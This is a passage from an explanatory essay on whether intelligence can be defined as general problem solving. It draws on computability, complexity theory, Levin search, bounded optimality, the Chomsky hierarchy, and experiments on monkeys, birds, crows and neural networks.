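Survival rarely allows that much time. A thirsty animal gains nothing from a method that would find water in a thousand years, and a mind that can run any program can also run one that never stops. Universality is more likely to help because people can follow instructions somebody else worked out, so one person's discovery can spread to everyone. The theory also cannot rank two people, or a person and a laptop, because all are Turing complete. *Problem Theory* opens with a warning that it does not explain how to solve any problem.

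### Majumdar's dilemma

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the idea of a universal problem solver fails for every class of problems. He criticizes a definition some people give of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, as a system that can solve any problem. If the class is unrestricted, it includes the halting problem, so no algorithm can succeed unless "solve" is weakened until it means nothing. If someone restricts the class enough to make success possible, "universal problem solver" is just a new name for competence in a limited domain. He concludes that the definition is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty".

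The impossibility applies only to a solver that must get every instance right. A weaker success criterion can still be meaningful. Some tools can prove that many ordinary programs stop, and give no answer for the rest. A tool that gives no answer for 5% of programs is better than one that gives no answer for 50%, though neither solves the halting problem.

"Conceptually empty" also seems too strong for a restricted class. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route, but engineers can still compare cars by agreeing on a route. Majumdar's own definition of generality works in much the same way:

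generality of A = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, and τ is a task from some chosen family (the problem class). The distribution μ (the weighting) determines how likely each task is to come up. Π is a performance score (the success criterion), and B is the resource budget, which covers computation, memory, training samples, time and the use of tools. Preparation is included in the system's starting state and any earlier tasks it has practised on. Majumdar allows talk of general ability but regards it as undefined until someone specifies these items, and his theorems about small changes to μ show how much the weighting matters.

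Most people who define intelligence as problem solving claim only that intelligent beings solve many problems, not all. *If Anyone Builds It*, for instance, states that human intelligence is not universal. The halting problem doesn't refute this weaker claim, since a solver can fail at infinitely many problems and still solve many others.

Defining intelligence as solving many problems still requires choosing a class of problems, because "many" can't be a simple count. An adding machine with room for unlimited digits can solve infinitely many sums, and Follower can get through infinitely many mazes without loops, so neither solves fewer instances than a person does. Majumdar's dilemma therefore rules out "solves every problem" as a definition, while "solves many problems" remains possible but needs a weighting, as the comparison between people and Deep Blue did.

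### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether humans are general problem solvers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and their generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines at once.

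Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system could, in theory, learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners than that they play chess imperfectly.

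"Universal" has two meanings here. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis does not claim this for humans. A universal machine can run any program, and he does claim something like this for the brain. However, he wrote of *learning* anything computable, which requires more than the ability to run any program. A laptop is universal even before anyone installs a learning program on it, so a universal system may learn poorly or not at all.

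LeCun answered at greater length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). The paper calls it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing-complete. Even if they are, it argues, humans have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and they feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. LeCun repeated the point at a summit in India, where he said that people can imagine only problems they can understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

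The sliver is tiny. A function that gives a yes or no for every 100-bit string has 2^100 (about 10^30) answers to specify, and most such functions have no description much shorter than the full list. Neither a brain nor all the world's computers together could store such a list, so humans are specialised only in the sense that every physical system is. Human blind spots are also easier to find than the paper suggests, since people discovered that they are bad at chess by writing programs that beat them.

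Most of the disagreement comes from the resources that each side has in mind.

| Resources allowed | What humans can do with them | Where the argument appears |
|---|---|---|
| One brain, no tools, a few minutes for each move | Play chess much worse than a computer | LeCun on chess |
| Many people, many centuries and any tools they can build | Invent chess, airliners and programs that beat them at chess | Hassabis on civilisation |
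| Unlimited time, memory and data | Learn anything computable, if Hassabis is right | Hassabis on Turing machines |

Chess shows how far apart these budgets are. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. With enough paper, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could follow the same program by hand and choose the same moves. If he took one minute per position and never slept, he would need about 380 years to do what Deep Blue did in one second. LeCun can accept that Carlsen could do this in principle, and Hassabis has already accepted that Carlsen has limited time and memory. As with Follower and Mapper, they could disagree without disputing any of the facts.

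Hassabis does not seem to think universality is enough for human-level intelligence, either. A month after the exchange, he told an audience at Davos that current AI systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). His post had described foundation models as approximate Turing machines, so he must think they lack something else.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system picks up new skills. They argue that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many, so a machine that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will probably be worse at proteins than a specialist. This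 argument depends on the tasks having little in common. A system that learns one method of addition can do infinitely many sums without learning each separately, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

Their proposal has the advantage of putting time back into the definition, which rules out the thousand-year search and Carlsen's 380 years. They decline to define which tasks are useful, which leaves the weighting open. The proposal also needs a rule about preparation. A laptop that can't play chess can play better than any human after a minute spent downloading a program, but few people would call that fast learning.

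## What changes when time and memory are limited?

A laptop with unlimited time can solve every problem a supercomputer can. When time is limited, which problems a computer can solve depends on how quickly the work grows as the problems get larger. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science that took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, sorts classes of problems by this growth.

### Finding an answer and checking one

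Suppose a host has promised to meet a list of conditions about who comes to a party. Each condition gives up to three options, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cat stays away", and is met if at least one of its options is true. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The host can easily check a proposed guest list by going through the conditions one by one. Finding a list that works may be much harder, because n people allow 2^n possible lists, and each extra person doubles the number.

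The table compares trying every list with an n³-step method for an easier problem. The machine takes a billion steps a second, and checking one list counts as one step.

| Size of the problem (n) | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | about 36 years |
| 70 | 0.3 milliseconds | about 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | about 40 trillion years |

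A machine a thousand times faster would cut the wait for 70 people to about 37 years. In a given amount of time, it would let the host handle only about 10 more people, while the n³ method could handle problems ten times as large.

A problem class belongs to P if some method solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually call these problems tractable. A class belongs to NP if a machine can check a correct answer in polynomial time. Strictly, both contain only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a suitable guest list exists. But the host could also use a fast method for that question to find a list, by deciding on one person at a time and checking after each decision whether a suitable list still exists.

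Everything in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything more, though 88% of the researchers who answered a 2019 poll thought it does. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that SAT is as hard as anything in NP, because a fast procedure can translate an instance of any NP problem into a set of conditions like the host's. A problem in NP with this property is called NP-complete, and the following year Richard Karp published a list of 21 such problems, including SAT. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and would be roughly the kind of general problem solver that Newell and Simon had wanted GPS to be.

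A small change to a class of problems can make them much easier. If each condition has only two options, the problem is in P. The host supposes that Ann stays away, which may force Ben to come, which may force Cat to stay away, and so on. If the chain ends in a contradiction, the host supposes that Ann comes instead, and if that fails too, no list works. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the host never has to revisit those decisions. With three options, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, so the host has to keep guessing.

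Memory is less of an obstacle here, because a machine can reuse it. A host who tries all 2^60 lists needs to write down only one at a time. Solving a 60-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^60 − 1 moves, but the solver only has to remember where the discs are. Memory runs out sooner when a method has to keep its earlier results, as the maze-walker Mapper does in its notebook.

### Levin's universal search

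In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single method that solves any problem whose answers a program can check, as long as some program can find an answer. It tries all possible programs but gives more time to the short ones.

The method works in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits and gives a program of l bits 2^(k − l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. No program may be the beginning of another, which limits round k to 2^k steps in total. The method checks what the programs print and stops when an answer passes. Otherwise, it starts round k + 1, which doubles the steps for each program from round k.

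Suppose that a program of l bits can find and check an answer in t steps. The search will reach that answer after at most about

4 × 2^l × t steps

The 2^l matters far more than the 4. If the program has 20 bits, the search takes about a million times as long as the program alone, so an answer the program computes in a millisecond takes the search about 17 minutes. If the program has 100 bits, the factor is about 10^30, and the search takes roughly 4 × 10^19 years. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters, and most useful programs are far longer. A machine a thousand times faster could find programs only about 10 bits longer in the same time.

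Since l doesn't depend on the size of the instance, the growth rate is still the best possible. If P equals NP, Levin's method already finds a guest list in polynomial time whenever one exists, even though nobody knows which program would produce it.

A general problem solver therefore exists in theory, and anyone could program it on a laptop. Unlike Levin's method, a good mathematician has a way of avoiding the factor of 2^l, so the definition of intelligence has to be almost entirely about efficiency.

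Preparation can reduce the factor. If the programming language already has a command for finding routes, a maze program that would otherwise need thousands of bits may need only 20. In the early 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber built a version of the search that could reuse code from earlier solutions. After training on a simple task with strings of symbols, it found a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 30 discs, which takes over a billion moves.

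*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any computable environment but needs unlimited computation. Researchers have run approximations of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a three-card version of poker without being told the rules. Hutter called this a breakthrough. It showed that one program could learn several games from scratch, but that is a long way from learning to act well in any computable environment.

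### Should the limit be part of the definition?

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a test of intelligence, proposed by the mathematician Warren Smith, that takes time into account. An algorithm generates problems and scores each answer. The solver can keep submitting better answers to the same problem or ask for the next one, which adds its last score to a running total. The solver's intelligence is this total as a function of time. One solver can therefore be ahead of another after a minute and behind after a day, and the test has no rule for deciding which matters more.

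To keep his test practical, Smith allowed only problems whose answers a machine can check in polynomial time. Legg and Hutter object that a practical restriction shouldn't be part of the definition of intelligence. If a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems than the test allows, they argue, those agents would surely be more intelligent, but the test couldn't measure the improvement. Their example is slightly wrong, because they call Smith's class P and imagine agents that can sometimes solve problems in NP. NP is the class of problems whose answers can be checked in polynomial time, so Smith's test already includes them. The objection still applies to problems outside NP, such as choosing the best move in a version of chess played on a very large board. As far as anyone knows, there's no quick way to check that a move is best, but a player who reliably found it would be impressive.

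Smith's restriction limits the tester's time, not the solver's. Legg and Hutter rightly object that the tester's convenience has nothing to do with the solver's intelligence. The solver's own time could still be relevant, though, and Levin's search suggests that it must be. Legg and Hutter also object that Smith left the choice of problems to researchers, who would contribute them to a common pool, and that his problems are passive, unlike those in the world, where a solver's actions change what it faces next.

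Counting the solver's time also raises the question of whether a faster machine is more intelligent or merely faster. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence", since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that IQ tests have time limits, so extra speed would raise a person's score. He also thinks a dog might learn decent chess with thousands of years of training, but admits this is speculation until someone can simulate a dog.

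Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that if P and NP differ, people will only ever solve certain classes of hard problems approximately, and improvements will come from more hardware and "not higher intelligence". SAT is a good counterexample. Trying every list takes 2^n steps, but the best known methods for conditions with three options take roughly 1.31^n in the worst case. Such a method could handle about 150 people in the time that exhaustive search needs for 60, if we ignore smaller factors. The host would need a machine about 10^27 times faster to match that by trying every list. SAT is still intractable, but better algorithms have sped it up far more than faster hardware could.

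### Why minds rarely meet the worst case

A complexity class describes the hardest instances of a problem as their size grows without limit. People and animals face particular instances of limited size, which are often much easier. Programs that solve SAT routinely handle instances from chip design with a million or more yes-or-no choices, because real circuits have a structure that the programs can exploit. Random instances also vary in difficulty. When there are few conditions per person, many lists are usually suitable, and when there are very many, a program soon finds a contradiction. The hardest random instances have about 4.3 conditions per person.

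The classes are also a poor guide to difficulty at any fixed size. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a huge list of best moves could cover them all, and chess therefore counts as easy in complexity theory. A method that takes n^100 steps also counts as tractable, though the machine in the table would need 40 trillion years to solve an instance of size 2.

Minds also accept approximate answers. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points, and it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. There are 181,440 different round trips through 10 points and about 6 × 10^16 through 20. For 20 points, a machine checking a billion trips a second would need nearly two years to check them all. In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw routes through 10 and 20 points on paper. The routes people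 drew were close to the best known and, on average, better than 99.9% of random ones. Matthew Dry and colleagues later used up to 120 points and found that the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. In these experiments, people's routes were about 1% longer than the best one for 10 to 20 points and about 11% longer for 120.

These people were solving an easier problem than finding the shortest route, so their results don't contradict complexity theory. With 120 points, they mostly fail to find the shortest route but usually come within 15% of it. For points on a flat map, computer scientists have found polynomial-time methods that come within any chosen percentage of the shortest route, though the methods slow down as the percentage shrinks. A map also helps people, because they can see the overall shape and the best route never crosses itself. But accepting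 approximate answers doesn't make every hard problem easy. If the travel costs come from an arbitrary table instead of a map, and P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within even a thousand times the lowest cost.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Some cognitive scientists think complexity theory can still constrain explanations of the mind. According to the tractable cognition thesis, which Iris van Rooij set out in a 2008 paper, people can have only mental abilities that a brain could carry out with realistic resources. A theory that people always find the best explanation of what they see must therefore be wrong or incomplete if finding that explanation is intractable. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) report that theories regularly turn out to be intractable. Researchers then usually look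 for the smallest change that makes the theory tractable and keeps its main idea.

Van Rooij argued in 2008 that equating "tractable" with polynomial time would rule out too much. She preferred a looser standard, called fixed-parameter tractability, which allows the number of steps to grow exponentially as long as that growth depends only on some feature of the problem that stays small in practice. For example, in the travelling salesman problem, if k of the n points lie inside the ring formed by the outermost ones, a known method finds the shortest route in about 2^k × k² × n steps. With 100 points and only 5 inside the ring, that is 80,000 steps. With 60 inside, it is about 4 × 10^23, far too many to be practical. MacGregor and Ormerod thought that the number of inside points also determined how hard people found the problem, though other psychologists have questioned their evidence.

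The looser standard fits human abilities better, but it makes the thesis harder to test. A theorist whose model looks intractable can often defend it by assuming that some quantity is small. The theorist then needs separate evidence that this quantity is small in the situations people face.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues use complexity theory to support a claimed proof that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

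Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

probability of a human-like response ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

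Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a random choice will be human-like 1% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n, the length of a situation's description. With a margin of 1/n and descriptions of 1,000 bits, a success rate of 1.1% would be enough.

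The proof links her task to another one, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which somebody supplies strings of bits with yes-or-no labels. Either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, on standard assumptions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets her standard.
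2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let her method learn from them.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect short program must exist, because that is the only alternative to there being no good one. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, since her method would have found something useful.
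5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So her method cannot exist.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the argument fails at the second step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that Dr Ingenia set out to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on examples from any source, as long as a fast program could generate them. Some of these sources produce labels with a cryptographic scrambling function, and there's no reason to expect a method that learns how people behave to work on those.

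Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the same proof to other tasks. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replace human behaviour, the proof would show that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular set of logical conditions intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether every condition has only two options, in which case the set can be solved quickly.

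Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. A learning method can have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for certain patterns) that suits this structure, just as the first networks to do well on ImageNet had one that suited images. In the definition's terms, the proof allows any preparation but then requires the solver to handle a far wider problem class than the one it prepared for.

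Someone could defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling functions, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people would need pen and paper to do this, and learning may become easy if the data include their written working. Without it, the task resembles predicting messages in a secret code without the key, and failing at that would show very little about intelligence. He argues only that nobody has proved human-like AI unlearnable, not that it is learnable. The journal that carried the original argument published his reply in 2026.

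His objection seems decisive against the claim of a proof, and there is also evidence against the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing systems fail even Dr Ingenia's low standard, and they extend this to single abilities such as language. But Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best text-compression programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English. Guessing blindly among 26 letters and a space would take about 4.75 bits, and humans need about 1. So programs were predicting what people write far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns growth without limit, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to the systems people build.

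Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P does equal NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ. But his own comparison with SAT suggests that evolution may have solved an easy instance of a hard class of problems, which would explain our existence whether or not P equals NP.

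### Bounded optimality

Complexity theory asks how work grows on any machine. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked instead what the best program would be for one particular machine. In a 1995 paper, they called an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environment it faces:

best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

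V is the expected score of program l on machine M in environments E. For example, suppose the machine sorts letters as they arrive. A slower program may read addresses more accurately, but if the letter has gone by before it finishes, a less accurate program that finishes in time is better. The best program therefore depends on the speed of the machine.

This separates the quality of a program from the quality of its hardware. Mapper fails in the six large mazes because its notebook fills up after 400 squares. If it then switched to keeping its right hand on the wall, it would reach the flag in all six, since they have no loops, and it would still solve the four small mazes. Mapper could therefore score 10 instead of 4 with the same notebook, so its program is far from bounded-optimal. A larger notebook would also raise its score to 10, but by improving the machine rather than the program.

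Finding the best program for a real machine is usually impractical, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in every sufficiently complex environment as the best program does on the original machine. This avoids rejecting a good program for being slightly slow. But a constant factor can be very large, as in Levin's search, so meeting the standard means little unless the factor is modest.

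Bounded optimality ties the resource budget to the machine, but someone still has to choose the environments, how often each occurs and what earns a score. It also can't rank solvers with different hardware. A thermostat may have the best possible program for its few parts, but few people would call it more intelligent than a person who uses their brain poorly. The definition also doesn't depend on who found the program. If Mapper's builder added the right-hand rule, Mapper would be much closer to optimal without having worked anything out for itself.

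## Can formal grammars rank problems, and with them minds?

Complexity theory ranks problems by how fast the work grows with their size, while formal language theory ranks them by the kind of memory a solver needs. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave formal language theory its modern form in the 1950s while trying to work out what rules could produce the sentences of English, and its ranking is known as the Chomsky hierarchy. Biologists have since used the hierarchy to compare monkeys, birds and people. If it measured difficulty well, it would supply the scale that Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" lacks.

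### Four levels of memory

In this theory, a language is any set of strings of symbols, whether or not they mean anything. A grammar is a finite list of rules for producing the strings. For example, these two rules produce every string of a's followed by the same number of b's:

S → ab

S → aSb

S is a placeholder that the rules replace. The second rule turns S into aSb and then into aaSbb, and the first rule turns that into aaabbb. Mathematicians write this language as a^n b^n.

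Every grammar has a matching machine that accepts exactly the strings the grammar produces. Higher levels of the hierarchy allow grammars with freer rules, and their matching machines need more flexible memory.

| Level | Example language | Memory | How the machine uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Strings with an even number of a's | A fixed number of states | Flips a switch at every a, and accepts if the switch ends where it started |
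| Context-free | a^n b^n | A stack, like a pile of trays with only the top one in reach | Adds a tray for each a, removes one for each b, and accepts if the trays and the b's run out together |
| Context-sensitive | a^n b^n c^n | A tape as long as the string | Crosses off one a, one b and one c on each pass, and accepts if nothing is left over |
| Unrestricted | Programs that eventually stop | The endless tape of a Turing machine | Runs the program, and accepts if it stops |

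Each level also contains every language from the levels below it. No fixed number of states is enough for a^n b^n. A machine with ten states, for example, can read anything from zero to ten a's, and at least two of these eleven possibilities must leave it in the same state. If these are three a's and seven a's, a machine that accepts aaabbb will also accept seven a's followed by three b's. A stack avoids this mistake, but it fails on a^n b^n c^n, roughly because checking the b's empties the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the c's.

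At the top level, a machine only has to accept the right strings. If a program runs forever, the machine running it never gives an answer and so has not solved the halting problem.

A language becomes a problem class when each string is treated as a problem instance, which is to decide whether the string belongs to the language. Casares regards problems and sets as the same thing, since every problem has a condition that picks out the set of its solutions. For example, in any single maze, the lists of steps that end at the flag form a regular language, because a machine can use the squares of the maze as its states. If each string also describes the maze, so that one machine has to check routes through all mazes, no fixed number of states is enough.

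### Monkeys that heard two patterns

Chomsky argued that English is not regular, because its clauses can nest. In "the mouse the cat chased ran", the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so each verb goes with the latest subject that doesn't yet have one. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, report that most linguists now place human languages slightly above the context-free level. In Swiss German, for example, verbs can follow the same order as their nouns, a pattern that context-free grammars cannot capture. If other animals can handle only regular patterns, that limit might explain why only humans have language.

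Fitch and Hauser (2004) looked for this boundary in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. They built strings from A syllables, spoken by a woman, and B syllables, spoken by a man. Ten tamarins listened to alternating strings, such as ABAB, for 20 minutes in the evening, and ten others listened to strings like AABB and AAABBB for the same time. The next morning, each monkey heard eight test strings, half of which broke its pattern. The researchers recorded how often it looked towards the loudspeaker, expecting it to look more often when a string surprised it.

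The tamarins that were used to the alternating pattern looked in response to 72% of the strings that broke it and 34% of those that kept it. The other group looked in response to 29% and 31%, respectively, and so gave no sign of noticing the difference. Undergraduates who listened for less than three minutes classified 93% of the strings correctly for the alternating pattern and 85% for the other. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins have a basic limit on the patterns they can pick up spontaneously.

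However, the undergraduates could have succeeded without matching any numbers. All the strings that broke the AABB pattern were alternating ones, so the students only had to notice whether the voice changed more than once. In *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, Perruchet and Rey repeated the experiment and found that people learned the language without using its nested structure. When the task forced them to use it, they showed no sign of learning. Later experiments included strings with unequal numbers of A's and B's, and people rejected these without being told to count. So people probably do compare the numbers, though they seem to count each block instead of pairing particular A's with particular B's. Counting without a limit also requires more than a machine with a fixed number of states.

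The monkeys' failure is also hard to interpret. They heard human speech and received no reward for telling the strings apart, so they might have done better with other sounds or with training.

### Starlings and zebra finches

In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) built strings from the rattles and warbles of starling song. They trained 11 starlings to respond to one of two patterns, ABAB or AABB, and hold back at the other. Nine birds learned to tell them apart, after between 9,400 and 56,200 trials. The first four to do so reliably could then tell the patterns apart in new strings, including longer ones with three or four sounds of each type. They also treated strings with unequal numbers of the two types, such as AAABB, differently from strings with equal numbers. This was better evidence than the undergraduates had given in the tamarin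 experiment, where no string had unequal numbers.

van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, suspected that such birds learn how particular sounds go together instead of an abstract pattern. They trained eight zebra finches on the same two patterns, then replaced both types of sound with new ones. Seven finches had to learn the task again from the beginning. The eighth coped with the change, but its responses to further test strings fitted simpler rules, such as attending only to the first two or last two sounds. The starlings never faced this change of sounds. Gentner and colleagues had tried to rule out simple rules by showing that their birds did worse on control strings, but van Heijningen and colleagues object that accuracy also falls on longer strings that do fit the pattern.

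No list of test strings could settle the matter, because every finite set of strings is regular. A machine can have a separate path of states for each string, so a few dozen states are enough to accept AABB, AAABBB and AAAABBBB and reject everything else. Gentner and colleagues concede that such a contrived rule remains possible, and say the same of experiments on people. Fitch and Friederici point out that many vertebrates can count exactly up to four or five, which is enough for nearly all the strings in these studies.

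If we accept that the starlings succeeded, the hierarchy puts them on the same side of the boundary as the undergraduates, even though the birds needed thousands of trials and the people needed three minutes.

### Crows and brackets

Brackets test nesting more directly, since each opening bracket has its own partner. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, trained two crows to peck brackets on a touchscreen in the orders { } and { [ ] }. They then showed the crows round and square brackets together for the first time and rewarded any order they chose. In 212 trials, the crows produced a nested order such as ( [ ] ) 80 times, a crossed order such as ( [ ) ] 38 times, and one complete pair after the other 17 times. Only two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random pecking would have produced about 18 nested answers.

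In an earlier study, adults from the United States and the Bolivian Amazon, American children, and rhesus monkeys had done the same task. The crows produced nested orders about as often as the children and more often than the monkeys, though the monkeys caught up after extra training.

Two habits learned in training could explain much of this. Opening brackets always came before closing ones, and [ always came just before ]. A crow that has pecked ( and [ could therefore choose ] out of habit and then ) because it is the only one left, without having to remember that the round bracket was still open.

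Success with three pairs is harder to explain this way, because the crow has to choose between two remaining partners after closing the innermost pair. With three pairs, the crows nested the brackets in 579 of 1,343 trials (43%), when chance would give less than 1%. Their success rate was lower, at 31%, but still far above chance when the test combined pairs that had held the same position in different training lists. The crows seem to have learned something more general than their training lists, though it may be a mixture of remembered positions and matching shapes.

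### Does a limited stack describe people better?

People also handle only a finite number of sentences in their lives, so someone could claim that human language is regular as well. Fitch and Friederici reply with an argument from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. In their example sentence, a clause about inviting a woman to lecture in New York puts 15 words between the subject, "woman", and its verb, "seems". A model that predicts each word from the 15 before it would need at least 4^15 probabilities, or over a billion. To learn them all in ten years, a child would have to learn more than three every second, day and night.

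This is a good objection to models that look back over a fixed number of words, but a machine with a fixed number of states doesn't have to work that way. It can switch to a state that means "the subject is singular" and stay there until the verb arrives, however many words come in between. Fitch and Friederici have a stronger argument, based on where people fail. A machine with a small stack handles long gaps well but fails when several clauses nest, and so do people. The small stack is a simpler description of how people process sentences than a long list of states, and it makes better predictions.

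### Did syntax and problem solving evolve together?

Casares applies the hierarchy to human evolution. A listener has to work out a sentence's structure in finite time, so it helps if the grammar is of a type that a machine can always finish parsing. Human grammars seem to be of this type. Turing completeness, which in his view only humans have, brings the risk of endless loops, so language neither requires nor benefits from it. Casares calls the mismatch between this ability and the needs of language the anomaly of syntax, and explains it by arguing that language and problem solving use the same computing machinery and evolved together.

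On his account, our ancestors first had words without sentences. Even a simple rule, such as naming the doer of an action first, would have made messages clearer, so communication drove the first steps towards syntax. Sentences then let people state problems, since a problem needs a placeholder, such as "who" or *x*, for its unknown answer. The advantages of solving more problems drove the last steps to Turing completeness.

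Casares suggests looking for a sudden increase in the variety of tools in the archaeological record. But growing populations or better memories could also produce one, and grammar leaves no direct trace in that record. He also predicts that syntax and problem solving develop together in children, but this would be weak evidence because many abilities improve at the same time in childhood. Casares also discusses a test involving Pirahã, an Amazonian language that the linguist Daniel Everett claims has no recursion. If nobody could translate "This sentence is false" into Pirahã, Casares would conclude that the language is not recursive. This would not count against his theory, though, because he thinks its speakers could still learn English.

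People who lose one ability and keep the other are more informative. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with brain damage who could no longer use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but could still do arithmetic, including sums with brackets. This suggests that language and arithmetic depend on different machinery in adults, although they might have shared it earlier in evolution. Casares also claims that species without Turing completeness need a genetic change to acquire new ways of solving problems. The starlings are a counterexample, because they learned to sort strings by a rule they don't need in the wild.

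### Neural networks on the hierarchy

AI researchers have also used the hierarchy to compare machines. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, trained over 20,000 small neural networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the hierarchy. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500, so a network had to learn a rule that also worked on longer strings. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and have a fixed-size memory, did well on the regular tasks. Networks with an added stack or tape could also learn some tasks from higher levels.

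Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, did not fit the pattern. They did little better than chance on the table's first example, whether a symbol appears an even number of times, but got over 90% on a sorting task that the researchers had placed two levels higher. Each network learned a single task from scratch and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's language models can do. The pattern of failures is still informative because it depends on how transformers compute.

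A transformer processes all the symbols of its input at once, in a fixed number of layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems that a certain kind of parallel circuit can solve. The circuit's depth does not increase with the length of the input, and its components can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.

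Such a circuit can recognise a^n b^n easily. Separate parts count the a's, count the b's and check that no a comes after a b, all at the same time. Some regular languages seem much harder for it. For example, suppose five different cups stand in a row, and each symbol in a string represents one way of rearranging them. The problem is to decide whether the whole string puts every cup back where it started. Mathematicians call this the word problem of the group S5. A machine with 120 states can solve it by tracking the cups, because they have only 120 possible arrangements.

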